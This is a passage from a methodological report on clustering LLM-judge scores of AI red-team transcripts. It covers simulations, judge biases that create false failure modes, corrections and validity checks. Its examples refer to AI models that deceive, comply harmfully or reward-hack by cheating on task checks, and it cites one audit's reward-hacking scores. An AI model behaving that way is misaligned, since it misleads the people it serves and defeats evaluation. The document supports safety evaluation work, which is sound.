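The exact limit, a separation of about 4.3, largely explains the simulation results. If the mixture gives the shifted points in each group their own component, we can use the published centres and covariances to calculate its overlap with the component for the unshifted points. When the error affects one variable, the overlap is about 0.7 for a small error, 0.4 for a medium one and 0.02 to 0.04 for a large one. Merging at a cut-off of 0.1 should therefore undo small and medium errors but not large ones. The merged mixture scored at least 0.98 in every condition with a small or medium systematic error on one variable. With a large error, it scored 0.834, 0.733 and 0.587 as the share of affected points rose from 10% to 40%.

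The merged mixture found an average of six clusters in that condition, and its ARI of 0.587 almost matches the 0.586 it would have scored if each of the three true groups had split cleanly into shifted and unshifted points. The mixture had apparently described the data very well, but three of the six groups existed only because of the error. A judge that badly overrates long transcripts could likewise turn three failure modes into six, and no merging rule based on overlap would recombine them.

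Merging can also join distinct groups. There was little risk of that here, because the true groups were between 7 and 12 standard deviations apart, but failure modes may be much closer. The two modes in the earlier example, which differ by one point on each of ten dimensions, have a separation of 3.16 and an overlap of 0.29, so a cut-off of 0.1 would merge them. The overlap between two components is the same whether the model's behaviour or the judge's bias separates them.

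A team can use its anchor set to choose a better cut-off. If the judge's error on long transcripts creates a separation of about 2.5, the overlap is 0.46, so a cut-off of 0.45 would undo the false split. That cut-off would also merge any real failure modes less than about 2.5 apart, but it would keep the pair at 3.16 separate.

### Why DBSCAN did worse

Pankowska and Oberski report that DBSCAN was more sensitive to error but do not identify the cause. One likely explanation is that displaced points formed bridges between dense regions, and DBSCAN then joined the regions into one cluster.

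The positions of the groups and the cluster counts both fit this explanation. A medium systematic error on all three variables moves points from the largest group into the space between the three groups, 7.5 units from their own group's centre, 8.1 from the second group's and 9.6 from the third's. When this error affected 40% of the points, DBSCAN found an average of 2.6 clusters, a count that apparently includes the noise points as one cluster, and its ARI was 0.015. An ARI near zero with so few clusters suggests that most points were in a single cluster.

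The choice of radius may have made bridging worse. The researchers chose a new radius for each condition from a plot of the distances between neighbouring points. Errors spread the points out, which tends to increase the radius chosen this way, and a larger radius lets DBSCAN connect points across wider gaps.

This could also explain why the noise label did not work as hoped. The researchers had wanted DBSCAN to label the erroneous points as noise and leave the real clusters intact. Although 100 to 400 points contained errors, the average number labelled noise stayed between 16 and 57 in all 36 conditions, compared with 36 on the error-free data. A larger radius leaves fewer points isolated. Points with the same systematic error are also neighbours of each other, so they may not look like outliers. A red team therefore can't rely on the noise label to remove the transcripts that its judge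 scored wrongly.

DBSCAN came closest to the merged mixture when a large systematic error affected one variable. Pankowska and Oberski also calculated an ARI using only the stable DBSCAN clusters in each condition. To measure stability, they reclustered 50 random resamples of the data and matched each original cluster with its counterpart in each resample. They divided the number of points the two clusters shared by the number in at least one of them. A cluster counted as stable if this ratio averaged more than 0.7.

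| Share of points affected | Merged mixture | DBSCAN, all clusters | DBSCAN, stable clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.834 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.699 | 0.736 |
| 40% | 0.587 | 0.530 | 0.626 |

The stable clusters score higher than the merged mixture in every row, but the comparison may not be fair. The paper does not explain how the calculation treated points outside the stable clusters. If the calculation left them out, DBSCAN had an easier set of points to classify. The figures for all clusters are the safer comparison, and DBSCAN scores slightly lower there.

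### How far the results apply to judges

The simulation favours mixtures, as Pankowska and Oberski acknowledge. Its groups were nearly round, which suits a Gaussian mixture, whereas DBSCAN is most useful for irregular shapes. The groups were also far enough apart to merge components aggressively without losing a real group.

Pankowska and Oberski chose the affected points at random. A judge's errors are more likely to depend on something about the transcript, such as its length. If that feature differs between failure modes, the errors can merge modes as well as split them. With compression, the error depends on the true score. Pankowska and Oberski did not test either kind of error, and they recommend both for future research.

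The direction of the errors also matters. When a systematic error affected all three variables, it raised the first and third and lowered the second. Only about 4% of the squared distance that a point moved came from a change in level. By contrast, a judge that adds the same amount to every dimension changes only the level.

A judge bias that shifts all dimensions equally can create a bridge only between failure modes that differ in level, such as a mild and a severe version of the same misbehaviour. For example, a deceptive mode might be centred on (8, 2, 2) and a harmfully compliant one on (2, 8, 2). If the judge adds two points to every score of some deceptive transcripts, they move to around (10, 4, 4). Their distance from the harmfully compliant centre grows from 8.5 to 9.2, so they do not form a bridge. DBSCAN may therefore be more robust to this form of judge bias than it was to the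 errors in the simulation.

The results for large systematic errors on all three variables are also odd. According to the paper, the same points received errors on every variable. Each group should then have split in two, as it did when the error affected one variable. With 20% of the points affected, the ARI should have been about 0.73, but the merged mixture scored 0.373. That is close to what we would expect if the researchers had randomly selected points separately for each variable, because each group could then split into as many as eight parts. If this guess from the published figures is right, we can learn little from these conditions about errors that affect all of a transcript's scores together, and the one-variable results are a better guide to subset shift.

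The study did not test HDBSCAN, the density method that ProbeLLM uses. A thin bridge should cause HDBSCAN less trouble because of how it handles sparse areas. This handling would protect it less against a large group of displaced points, which can be dense enough to form a bridge or a cluster of its own.

### K-means, Ward's method and latent profile analysis

In a follow-up study, *The effect of measurement error on clustering*, Pankowska, Oberski and colleagues (2025) compared three other popular methods: k-means, Ward's method and latent profile analysis. Ward's method starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose merger adds least to the squared distances within clusters. Latent profile analysis is a mixture model that usually assumes the variables are uncorrelated within each group.

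Latent profile analysis handled error best. Its clusters were trustworthy when random error affected one variable, while k-means and Ward's method misclassified points. But all three methods gave severely biased results when the error was systematic or affected more variables.

This supports mixtures over k-means for mild random error, but it doesn't make latent profile analysis a good choice for a judge with halo. Halo violates the method's main assumption by creating correlation between variables, which random error on one variable does not do.

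### Finding clusters where none exist

The studies so far tested whether methods could recover real groups in the data. In *Clusters that are not there*, Toffalini, Gambarota and colleagues (2024) examined how often methods find several clusters in data that contain only one group.

They generated 700 points on four variables and allowed each method one to five clusters. For the mixture, they chose the number of clusters with BIC. For k-means, they first applied the Duda-Hart test, which checks whether splitting the data in two is a significant improvement on leaving them whole. If it was, they chose the number with the best silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. They ran each simulation 100 times.

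When every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.35, k-means found two clusters in all 100 runs, while the mixture found more than one in only 5%. When the variables were uncorrelated but mildly skewed (a skewness of 0.5), the mixture found more than one cluster in 48% of runs and k-means did in 1%.

Halo and ceilings can produce these conditions in a judge's scores. If a failure mode's scores would otherwise be independent, halo acting as shared noise creates a correlation of 0.35 between them once its standard deviation reaches about 0.73 times that of the independent variation. Real co-occurrence adds to this. *LLM Judges as Raters* found raw correlations well above 0.35 between the judges' scores for different essay traits. Toffalini and colleagues warn that k-means can go wrong with correlations as weak as 0.1.

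A ceiling on scores skews their distribution. The earlier example of a failure mode with scores capped at 10 has a skewness of about −0.8. The mixture found too many clusters in nearly half of the runs on data less skewed than that, and the direction of the skew doesn't matter. More data can make the problem worse. With about 1,000 points and a skewness of 0.5, the mixture was almost certain to find too many clusters.

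Toffalini and colleagues did not merge the mixture's components. Two components that describe the same lopsided group usually overlap, so merging would probably have removed many of these false clusters, as it did for small errors in the simulation by Pankowska and Oberski. The 48% figure therefore applies when each component is counted as a cluster, and may not apply when components are merged.

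The pattern of correlations can also affect the number of clusters. K-means usually found two clusters when all pairs of variables had similar correlations, but more often found three, four or five when six variables formed three strongly correlated pairs. A rubric that scores nearly the same quality under several names could change the number of clusters in this way, even if the judge showed no halo effect.

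Finding the expected number of clusters is weak evidence that they match real groups. In another simulation, Toffalini and colleagues created two real groups that differed by half a standard deviation on each of four variables correlated at 0.35. K-means found two clusters in every run, but the average ARI was only 0.06. The groups were so close that no method could have sorted them well. K-means found two clusters because the variables were correlated, and it would have found two even without real groups.

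A check for judge halo has to use the correlation between the judge's errors on the anchor set, measured before any clustering, because the halo may not show up in correlations within clusters. Toffalini and colleagues applied k-means to a single group with two variables correlated at 0.50, and it split the group in half. Within the two halves, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.02. A red team that checked correlations within k-means clusters could conclude that its judge had no halo, when k-means had only cut the transcripts into high scorers and low scorers.

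### When mixtures fail too

The 5% error rate for mixtures with correlated data depended on having enough points. An earlier paper, *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda* (Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues, 2022), simulated one group of 200 points on eight variables with a correlation of 0.30. The mixture split this group into two to four clusters in all 1,000 runs.

BIC's penalty for extra parameters is probably part of the reason. The software compares mixtures with different kinds of covariance matrix. In eight dimensions, a single component with a full covariance matrix, which lets it tilt, has 44 parameters. Two components that share one set of variances, with no correlations, have only 25. With 200 points, the penalty on the single tilted component is about 50 log-likelihood units larger. Two or more untilted components in a row can therefore get a better BIC score, even if the tilted one fits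 better.

A stronger correlation can help a mixture recognise a single group, because a tilted cluster then improves the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. In the 2022 simulations, mixtures usually recognised a single group with correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 if they had at least 250 points. With correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, the risk of false clusters was high with fewer than about 1,000 points. The average error correlation in *LLM Judges as Raters*, 0.26, falls in this lower range. The correlation in a red team's scores will usually differ from this average, because it also reflects real co-occurrence and independent variation.

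The false clusters generally differed only in overall level. One had low averages on nearly every variable, another had moderate averages, and another had high ones. A halo effect should produce the same pattern.

The same paper reviewed 191 published studies that used clustering to sort people into groups. None concluded there was only one group, and about a third did not test that possibility. In nearly half, the clusters differed mainly in whether people scored high or low on everything. Some of those groups may be real, but the pattern is common enough that a red team should be suspicious of a list of "mild", "moderate" and "severe" clusters. The team should also always use a method that can return a single cluster, which k-means with a silhouette score alone cannot do.

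### Matching the method to the bias

A team can test clustering methods on simulated scores before using them on real ones. It generates score vectors from a single group, with the correlation and skew it expects from its judge, and counts how often each method finds more than one cluster. Toffalini and colleagues provide free code and a web tool that do this for k-means and Gaussian mixtures. The simulation should use as many points as the campaign has transcripts, because the results can change a lot with sample size.

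For a judge with **halo**, a mixture with full covariance matrices is the best choice if there are enough transcripts. As a rough guide from the 2022 simulations, the team needs at least 250 if correlations are strong and about 1,000 if they are weaker, and more if there are several failure modes or more than a dozen dimensions. With fewer transcripts, the team can drop overlapping dimensions or use a covariance matrix with one common factor, which has fewer parameters. K-means is the worst choice, and a mixture that rules out correlations is not much better. HDBSCAN might do reasonably well, because a stretched cluster is still one dense region, but none of these studies tested it. Toffalini and colleagues left out density methods because these methods need nearly empty gaps between clusters, which psychological data rarely have. Judge scores may not have such gaps either.

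For a **subset shift**, the choice of method matters only if the shift is smaller than the distance between real failure modes. A mixture with merging can then remove the false split between long and short transcripts, provided the team sets the merging cut-off between those two distances. If the shift is as large as the real differences, any merging that removes the false split will also combine real failure modes.

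No simulation covers compression, but the earlier algebra counts against k-means. A full-covariance mixture can give more weight to a small difference if the scatter in that direction is also small.

If the judge's scores hit a ceiling, the team should not treat the number of mixture components as the number of failure modes. Merging components should help, and k-means is a useful check because mild skew hardly affected it, although a halo effect would make that check unreliable. If the judge keeps using a few favourite scores, the team should avoid density methods, and a mixture model needs a minimum component width.

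This advice applies to score vectors with a modest number of dimensions. Embeddings have many more. The model that ProbeLLM uses produces 1,536 numbers per text by default, so one full covariance matrix would have more than a million parameters. A team that clusters written descriptions must either reduce the dimensions before fitting a mixture or use a density method, and the simulations provide little evidence about which works better.

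Using two methods is worthwhile, but agreement between them does not show that the judge is right. When one variable had a large systematic error, the merged mixture and DBSCAN had similar scores, and both found groups that the error had created. When the bias is that large, the team has to correct the judge's scores or use a method that models the error. *Clustering in general measurement error models* (2018) shows that modeling the error can recover the error-free clusters with enough data.

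## Correcting the scores or modelling the error

A team that knows how its judge errs can correct the scores before clustering or use a clustering method that models the error. Most corrections also remove or distort some real information, so the right choice depends on which bias the team found with the anchor set and which differences between failure modes it wants to keep.

### Subtracting each transcript's mean

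The simplest correction is to subtract each transcript's mean score from all of its scores, leaving only the differences between dimensions. This completely removes any error that is equal on all dimensions, whether the cause is the transcript's length or a bad overall impression, and it needs no human scores.

Subtracting each transcript's mean score also removes real differences in level. A grave failure that scores (8, 4, 3) and a milder one that scores (6, 2, 1) both become (3, −1, −2). A transcript that is bad in every way, at (8, 8, 8), becomes identical to a harmless one at (1, 1, 1). A team can recover some of this information by clustering the adjusted scores and then comparing the original levels within each cluster, though any difference may still be the judge's error.

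Psychologists face the same trade-off when they sort people by their scores on several scales. Morin, Boudrias and colleagues (2016), in *Further Reflections on Disentangling Shape and Level Effects in Person-Centered Analyses*, warn that strong differences in level can hide differences in shape. They also discuss an earlier attempt to solve this by adding an overall score to the original ones. It performed poorly, perhaps because the original scores already reflected the overall level, so the analysis counted it twice.

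Subtracting the mean is less effective when a judge shifts some scores more than others. In the earlier ceiling example, a judge turned (9, 2, 2) into (10, 5, 5). After subtraction, the first score is 3.3 above the mean instead of 4.7. Subtraction also doesn't remove compression, because compression affects only the shape. The compressed centres in the earlier example are 1.70 apart before and after subtraction.

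The corrected scores of each transcript add up to zero, so the last score follows from the others and a Gaussian mixture's full covariance matrix has no inverse. Dropping any one dimension after the subtraction solves this without losing information.

### Calibrating on anchors

Calibration uses the anchor set to estimate the judge's error and then removes it from all the scores. Correcting the average is easy. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied a judge that scored strictly and compressed the range of scores. Its average score was 3.02, against a human average of 3.78. With as few as 100 anchors, all four corrections tested brought the judge's average to within 0.08 of the human average. But as the paper points out, replacing every score with the human average would correct the average just as well, and that would remove the differences between scores that clustering needs.

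Subtracting one offset per dimension leaves the distances between transcripts unchanged, so it cannot repair a false split. It is still worthwhile before applying a fixed gate or pooling scores from several judges.

The team has to calibrate each subset separately to remove a subset shift. Suppose the judge scores long transcripts 1.5 points too high on every dimension and short ones correctly, and half the transcripts are long. Subtracting the overall offset of 0.75 from every score leaves the long transcripts 0.75 too high and the short ones 0.75 too low, so the judge's error still differs by 1.5 points between them. Subtracting 1.5 from the long transcripts alone removes that difference. The team must subtract the judge's average *error* on long transcripts, not its average *score*, because long conversations may really contain worse behaviour.

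Calibration also leaves some error because it only estimates the shift. If a transcript's average error has a standard deviation of 1 point, estimating the shift from 50 long and 50 short anchors gives a standard error of 0.2 points. In the earlier example with ten independent dimensions, a shift had to reach 0.95 points to split a failure mode, so a remaining shift of about 0.2 should be harmless.

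The number of anchors for each combination of features falls quickly as the team adds features. Two lengths, five languages and two refusal styles make 20 combinations, so a set of 100 anchors has only five for each. The difference between any two combinations then has a standard error of 0.63. Estimating one effect for length, one for each language and one for refusal style takes far fewer parameters, but it assumes that the effects add up.

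Researchers have proposed similar corrections for other uses of judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) suggests estimating a judge's error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's result and combining the two, but warns that the extra parameters may make the estimates unstable. This method corrects an overall figure, such as the share of responses that fail, whereas clustering needs a corrected score for every transcript.

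*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses multicalibration, which aims to make a judge's confidence accurate within many groups at once. One group might be comparisons in which one answer is much longer than the other. The method can use text embeddings as well as the judge's original scores, and is meant to correct some biases that nobody has specified in advance. That would be useful to a red team that doesn't know which features affect its judge, but the team would need to adapt the method to score vectors and test it on them.

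### Averaging repeated calls

Averaging several calls to the judge reduces random error, which makes it the most direct remedy when compression has left two modes too close together. In the earlier compression example, the centres of the deceptive and harmfully compliant modes ended up 1.70 apart, and the judge then added noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging k independent calls divides that standard deviation by √k, so if the noise is the only spread within each mode,

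D = 1.70 × √k

Two calls raise the separation to 2.40, which is enough for two peaks, and four raise it to 3.39. The best possible dividing line would put about 20% of transcripts in the wrong mode with one call and about 4.5% with four. If transcripts of the same mode also varied with a standard deviation of 1 before the compression, four calls would give a separation of 3.15.

This calculation holds only if the noise is independent between calls. If half of the noise variance comes from a misreading that the judge repeats every time, four calls give a separation of only 2.15, and no number of calls can raise it above 2.40.

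Judges seem to differ widely in how much their scores vary between calls. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran 50 trials per question and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to noise within the judge. Averaging four calls would reduce that noise to about 17% of the remaining variance, and averaging nine to about 8%. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the differences between three judges were two to four times as large as the variation in one judge's scores over ten runs. Averaging repeated calls to one of those judges would leave most of the disagreement between them. A team can check which case is closer to its own by scoring the anchors several times.

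Setting the judge's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero is not a substitute. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a temperature of zero reduced inconsistency without eliminating it. Some variation can even help when the judge has to give whole numbers. If its underlying assessment is always 4.4, it gives a 4 every time. If the assessment varies around 4.4 from call to call with a standard deviation of 1, the judge gives a mix of 3s, 4s, 5s and other scores, and their average approaches 4.4.

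Averaging also sharpens false clusters, as the earlier example with five judges showed. Averaging four calls to one of those judges would raise the separation between long and short transcripts to 2.0, the threshold for two peaks. If the team first calibrates by length, reducing the shift from 0.5 points to 0.2, the separation after four calls is 0.8. A team that averages should therefore also calibrate by feature.

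### Rescaling compressed scores

Rescaling the scores to undo the judge's compression doesn't improve the separation between clusters. If the anchors show that the judge preserves only 20% of the differences in shape, multiplying each score's distance from the transcript's mean by five returns the compressed centres to (8, 2, 2) and (2, 8, 2), which are 8.49 apart. But it also raises the standard deviation of the noise in the shape from 1 to 5, so the separation is 8.49/5, or 1.70, the same as before.

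Rescaling can improve k-means clustering, but not a Gaussian mixture with full covariance matrices, which already allows for different amounts of spread in different directions. In the earlier example, k-means grouped the compressed scores by seriousness because differences in level had kept their full size. Rescaling makes the differences in shape larger than the differences in level, so k-means splits the transcripts along the right direction. It still misplaces about one in five, because the modes overlap as much as before.

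Averaging four calls without rescaling would not fix k-means either. The modes would be well separated, but the transcripts would still differ more in seriousness, so k-means would still split them by seriousness. The team needs to average the calls and then either rescale the shape or subtract each transcript's mean. Rescaling keeps the level but needs an accurate estimate of the compression. Neither step can recover a difference that rounding has removed on every call.

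### Modelling halo as a common factor

A mixture model with a common factor accounts for halo within the clustering. Each component has its own centre, and one continuous factor raises or lowers all of a transcript's scores together. With 38 dimensions, each extra component adds 115 parameters, compared with 780 if each component had a full covariance matrix.

In *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, Lubke and Neale (2006) simulated ten variables for about 200 people who all belonged to one group, with a single common factor linking the variables. When they fitted only latent profile models, which rule out correlations within groups, the best fit had three groups. After they added models with common factors, the model with the best BIC was the correct one, with one group and one factor, in 93% of the datasets.

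The common factor can also hide real groups. Lubke and Neale simulated two groups with no common factor and a separation of 1.5. The correct model never had the best BIC, and a model with one group and a common factor had the best BIC on average. At a separation of 3, the correct model had the best BIC 97% of the time. In the failed cases, the common factor explained little of the variation in the scores, which could have alerted a careful analyst. A red team can also guard against this error by fixing the strength of the factor at the amount of halo measured on the anchors.

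Subtracting each transcript's mean is an extreme version of this approach. It removes level completely, so it gives the same separation as a common-factor model would if the halo were infinitely strong. With moderate halo, the common-factor model still uses level to some extent. In the earlier example, two modes that differed by one point on all ten dimensions had a separation of 0.95 under halo, and subtracting the mean would reduce it to zero.

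Morin and colleagues point out that the model assumes every group has the same average on the common factor. Groups can still differ on individual dimensions, but the model attributes much of any overall difference in severity to the factor. It may therefore merge mild and severe versions of a failure mode into one group.

They propose dividing the scores into a general factor and several specific factors, then clustering on all of them. This preserves differences in severity. In red-team scores, though, the general factor would contain the judge's halo effect as well as the model's real tendency to misbehave, so this approach suits a judge with little halo effect.

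### Clustering with a known amount of error

Some methods take an estimate of each point's error as an input. *Clustering Data with Measurement Errors* (Kumar, Patel and Orlin, 2002) gives an example with four sample averages on a line, where A and B are close together on the left and C and D are close together on the right. Any ordinary method would pair A with B and C with D. But A and B each come from 10,000 observations, so even the small gap between them is unlikely to be chance, while C and D each come from only 100. Once the calculation includes these errors, the correct grouping, A with C and B with D, is 16 times as likely as the obvious one.

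kError is a version of k-means that gives precise points more weight in each cluster's centre and measures a point's distance from each centre in units of that point's own error. A test of the method grouped 13 sets of estimated regression coefficients and used the groups to make predictions. The mean squared error was 3.55 with kError, 5.54 with k-means and 4.59 with no clustering, so clustering that ignored the errors in the coefficients gave worse predictions than not clustering.

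Kumar and colleagues assume that all members of a cluster have the same true value. This assumption fits failure modes poorly, because two deceptive transcripts can differ in how deceptive they are. Their hierarchical method, hError, stops merging clusters when the remaining differences are too large for error to explain. With ten dimensions and an error variance of 1 on each, two transcripts can differ by up to about 1.9 points on every dimension and still merge. Averaging four judge calls reduces this to about 1 point, so a more precise judge would make the method split real failure modes into smaller pieces.

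Bovy, Hogg and Roweis (2011), in *Extreme deconvolution*, avoid that assumption. They developed their method to estimate the velocities of nearby stars, where the measurement error differs from star to star. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the true values when only noisy values are available. For a transcript's observed score vector xᵢ and true vector vᵢ, the model is

xᵢ = Rᵢvᵢ + noise, where the noise has mean zero and known covariance Sᵢ

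The matrix Rᵢ describes how the true values produce the observed ones. In the simplest case it changes nothing. It can also leave out a dimension that the judge did not score. If component j has weight αⱼ, centre mⱼ and true covariance Vⱼ, the log-likelihood is

log L = Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ αⱼ N(xᵢ | Rᵢmⱼ, RᵢVⱼRᵢᵀ + Sᵢ) ]

Here N is the density of a bell-shaped component with the given centre and covariance. The last term adds the real spread within a failure mode to the judge's error on that transcript. The fitting procedure estimates each transcript's true scores by moving the observed scores towards the component centres, more strongly when the error is large. It then uses these estimates to update the centres and covariances, and repeats both steps.

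The error covariance Sᵢ can account for halo by allowing the judge's errors on different dimensions to be correlated. A team can estimate Sᵢ, including these correlations, from the judge's errors on the anchors. Using repeated calls alone would give too small an estimate, because they miss errors that stay the same across calls.

If Sᵢ is the same for every transcript, the method has little advantage over an ordinary mixture with full covariance matrices. The main difference is that no component can be narrower than the judge's error, which stops components from shrinking onto groups of identical scores. The method helps more when the judge is much less consistent on some transcripts than on others.

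The method handles random error better than bias because it assumes the noise averages zero. Suppose two failure modes are centred at 3 and 8 on one dimension, with equal weights and a real variance of 1. The judge scores a long transcript 6, and its error variance on long transcripts is 4. An ordinary mixture with the correct centres and variances, but no allowance for error, would give a 92% probability that the transcript belongs to the higher mode. Including the error variance lowers this to 62%.

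Now suppose the judge also scores long transcripts two points too high on average. Subtracting that bias gives a corrected score of 4 and an 82% probability that the transcript belongs to the lower mode. Allowing for random error had only reduced the probability assigned to the wrong mode, without changing which mode was more likely. The team can subtract a known bias from xᵢ before fitting the model, but it has to estimate the bias from anchors or controlled edits because it can't do so from the scores alone.

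### Simulation and density methods

Another approach is to simulate error-free data. *Clustering in general measurement error models* estimates the distribution of the true values, then draws artificial points from it and clusters those. The points do not correspond to particular transcripts, so a red team would use the resulting cluster centres to group its real transcripts.

Astronomers have used a simpler variant to look for distinct groups of stars. *Robust statistical tools for identifying multiple stellar populations in globular clusters* (2021) added random error to each observed value, clustered the result and repeated this 50 times. The observed values already contained measurement error, so the procedure adds more error instead of removing what was there. It is more useful for checking whether clusters are stable than for recovering the true ones. The added error also averages to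 zero, so a cluster created by a large, consistent bias could appear in all 50 rounds.

For density methods, Habich, Volk and colleagues (2008), in *Error-Aware Density-Based Clustering of Imprecise Measurement Values*, adapted DBSCAN to measurements from semiconductor manufacturing. Their version replaces each point with the region in which its true value might lie. It then combines the smallest and largest possible distances between two regions:

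distance = (1 − λ) × largest distance + λ × smallest distance

If two transcripts score 4 and 7, each with an error of up to 1 point, their true scores could be between 1 and 5 points apart. The parameter λ sets which distance in that range the method uses, so a λ of 0.25 gives 4 and a λ of 0.75 gives 2. The analyst has to choose λ, and in Habich and colleagues' test the number of clusters rose as λ increased. They suggest running the method with many values of λ and favouring clusters that persist. They report better manufacturing results on real data but give no figures.

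Their method treats every position in the region as equally likely. If the judge scores long transcripts three points too high and the region extends only one point either way, the true score is outside the region. A wider region could include it but would also make real differences harder to detect.

### When the judge works differently in each failure mode

A judge may use a rubric differently for different kinds of failure. It might count a vague answer as evidence of deception in a conversation about finance, but not in one about coding. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same questionnaire works differently in different groups.

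In *Class Enumeration and Parameter Recovery of Growth Mixture Modeling*, Kim and Wang (2017) simulated two groups of people who answered six questions on four occasions. Two of the questions worked differently in the two groups. Kim and Wang averaged the six answers on each occasion, as researchers often do, and fitted a mixture model to the averages.

They expected this to create false groups, but it rarely did. When the groups had the same true averages, BIC chose a single group at least 99% of the time. The biases were probably too diluted to cause a split. In one condition, two of the six answers were 0.6 points too high, which raises the average by only 0.2. With the simulation's variances, that gives a separation of at most about 0.3. A subset shift that affects every dimension isn't diluted this way, so this result is little evidence that such a shift would be harmless.

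When the groups really did differ, the bias exaggerated the difference, because Kim and Wang had given the higher-scoring group the higher bias. With 1,000 people, BIC found both groups in 65% of datasets when scores on the two questions were 0.3 points too high and in 82% when they were 0.6 points too high. The larger bias made the groups easier to find but the estimates of their difference less accurate.

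Latent profile analysis has a similar weakness when each input is an average of several questions. It often finds the right number of groups if the bias is small and the groups are large, equally sized and well separated, but even then its estimates of the differences between groups can be severely biased. A red team could therefore find the right number of failure modes but misjudge which are more serious.

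Kim and Wang modelled the six answers separately and let each question work differently in each group. The estimated differences between groups were then generally unbiased, though their statistical model underestimated how differently the questions worked. To do the same, a red team would need several questions for each dimension, such as whether the AI model stated something false, whether it knew the statement was false and whether it hid relevant facts.

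The approach also needs some questions that work the same way in every failure mode, as four of the six did in the simulation. If the judge overrates every answer about deception by a similar amount in one mode, there is nothing to compare those answers with, and the bias will show up in the model as a real difference. Human scores on anchors from each mode are then the only way to correct the bias.

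### Matching the correction to the bias

| Bias | Correction | What it costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same offset on every transcript | Subtract the average error on each dimension before using a gate, using cosine similarity or pooling judges | Cannot restore differences lost at the ceiling |
| Same error on all dimensions of some transcripts | Calibrate by transcript feature, or subtract each transcript's mean | Calibration needs anchors in every subset; subtracting the mean erases real differences in level |
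| Halo as shared noise | Use a mixture with a common factor or known error covariance, or subtract each transcript's mean | The mixtures can merge mild and grave versions of one failure; subtracting the mean removes level entirely |
| Compression towards the transcript's mean | Average independent calls; for k-means, also rescale the shape or subtract the mean | Cannot remove errors that the judge repeats |
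| Random error that varies between calls or transcripts | Average calls, or use extreme deconvolution | Can sharpen a false split if a subset shift remains |
| Rubric works differently in each failure mode | Model several questions per dimension, or calibrate on anchors from each mode | The model needs some questions that work the same way in every mode |

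## Testing whether a reported failure mode is real

Even after careful clustering and correction, a cluster may exist only because of the judge. A team can test for this in six ways, listed roughly from least to most effort. The first three reuse existing scores, the next two need new judge calls, and the last needs people.

| Check | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recluster random subsamples | The mode doesn't depend on a few transcripts | There are too few transcripts, or the method is unstable |
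| Cluster simulated scores from a single group | Correlation and skew alone don't explain the clusters | The scores give no good evidence of separate modes, though separate modes may exist |
| Add or subtract a known shift | A bias of the measured size doesn't explain the mode | A plausible bias could explain it |
| Rescore with another judge | The mode isn't peculiar to one judge, though both may share a bias | The mode depends on the judge, but either judge may be right |
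| Edit only the suspected feature | That feature doesn't drive the judge's scores | The judge is reacting to the feature |
| Have people read the transcripts, then fix one mode | People recognise the mechanism, and it responds to its own fix | Two reported modes may be one, or the definition may be poor |

### Resampling

The simplest check is to cluster a random 80% of the transcripts and repeat this perhaps 100 times, drawing a new sample each time. A failure mode that keeps disappearing is probably based on too few transcripts.

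In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) ran a test of this kind on reasoning errors in mathematics, logic and code. A language model compared wrong solutions with correct ones and named the failure modes in each of six groups of similar problems. Yang kept five modes per group, then repeated the procedure on random subsamples of 5, 10, 20 and 40 problems, three times at each size.

The Jaccard index measured overlap as the number of modes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share four modes score 4/6, or 0.67, and two that share three score 3/7, or 0.43. The averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.00, so the lists typically had four or five modes in common. Their order of importance was much less stable. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.00 and 0.71.

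Yang concludes that the method identifies modes reliably from only 10 to 20 problems. The figures support only the narrower claim that the same procedure tends to produce the same names. A language model that ignored the solutions and always listed the same five mistakes would score a perfect 1.00.

Resampling also cannot detect a subset shift. If a judge overrates long transcripts, each random subsample contains about the same share of them, with the same inflated scores, so the false split reappears every time.

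Repeating the judge calls has the same limitation, and the software may also return stored answers instead of calling the judge again. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how finely judge-scored benchmarks can separate AI systems. At first, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. A team should check that each repeat is a new call.

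New transcripts are a stronger test than resampled ones, especially if a different auditor model produces them. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Grok 4.5 averaged 4.8 out of 10 for reward hacking (cheating on a task's checks) when another copy of Grok ran the audit, but 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol did. A failure mode that appears with only one auditor may still be real, but researchers should report which auditor they used.

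### A null simulation

As the simulations by Toffalini and colleagues showed, correlated or skewed scores can produce clusters when there is only one group. A team can find out how often its own method does this:

1. Measure the correlations between dimensions in the real scores.
2. Draw the same number of points from a single bell-shaped cloud with those correlations.
3. On each dimension, replace the lowest simulated value with the lowest real score, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. This restores the ceilings, skew and favourite numbers, and roughly preserves the correlations.
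4. Cluster the result with exactly the settings used on the real scores.
5. Repeat 200 times.

Suppose the real scores gave three clusters, and 12 of the 200 simulated datasets gave three or more. The estimated probability of getting three or more clusters from a single group is (12 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 6.5%, which is weak evidence for three modes. If the team sets the number of clusters in advance, as in k-means, the count can't vary, so they should compare a measure of fit instead.

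A fail doesn't prove there is only one mode, because real modes also create correlations, and the simulation copies these without the gap between the modes. A subset shift can still produce a pass, since it can leave a real gap in the scores. To test for that, the team can simulate a single group, add the shift it measured on its anchors to the right share of points, and see whether the reported split appears.

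Real data can also serve as a null. Anand generated several sets of answers from the same system under identical settings, so the true difference between them was zero. The usual procedure still found a difference in 2.5% of cases. A red team could collect 50 transcripts of one well-understood failure and check that its method returns one cluster. The team should read the transcripts first, because a model can fail in several ways from the same seed.

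### Adding a known shift

To test whether length explains a split, the team subtracts a quarter of a point from every score of the long transcripts, clusters again, and repeats with larger subtractions. It also tries adding points. The team can then compare the size of shift at which the list of modes changes with the shift it measured on the anchors.

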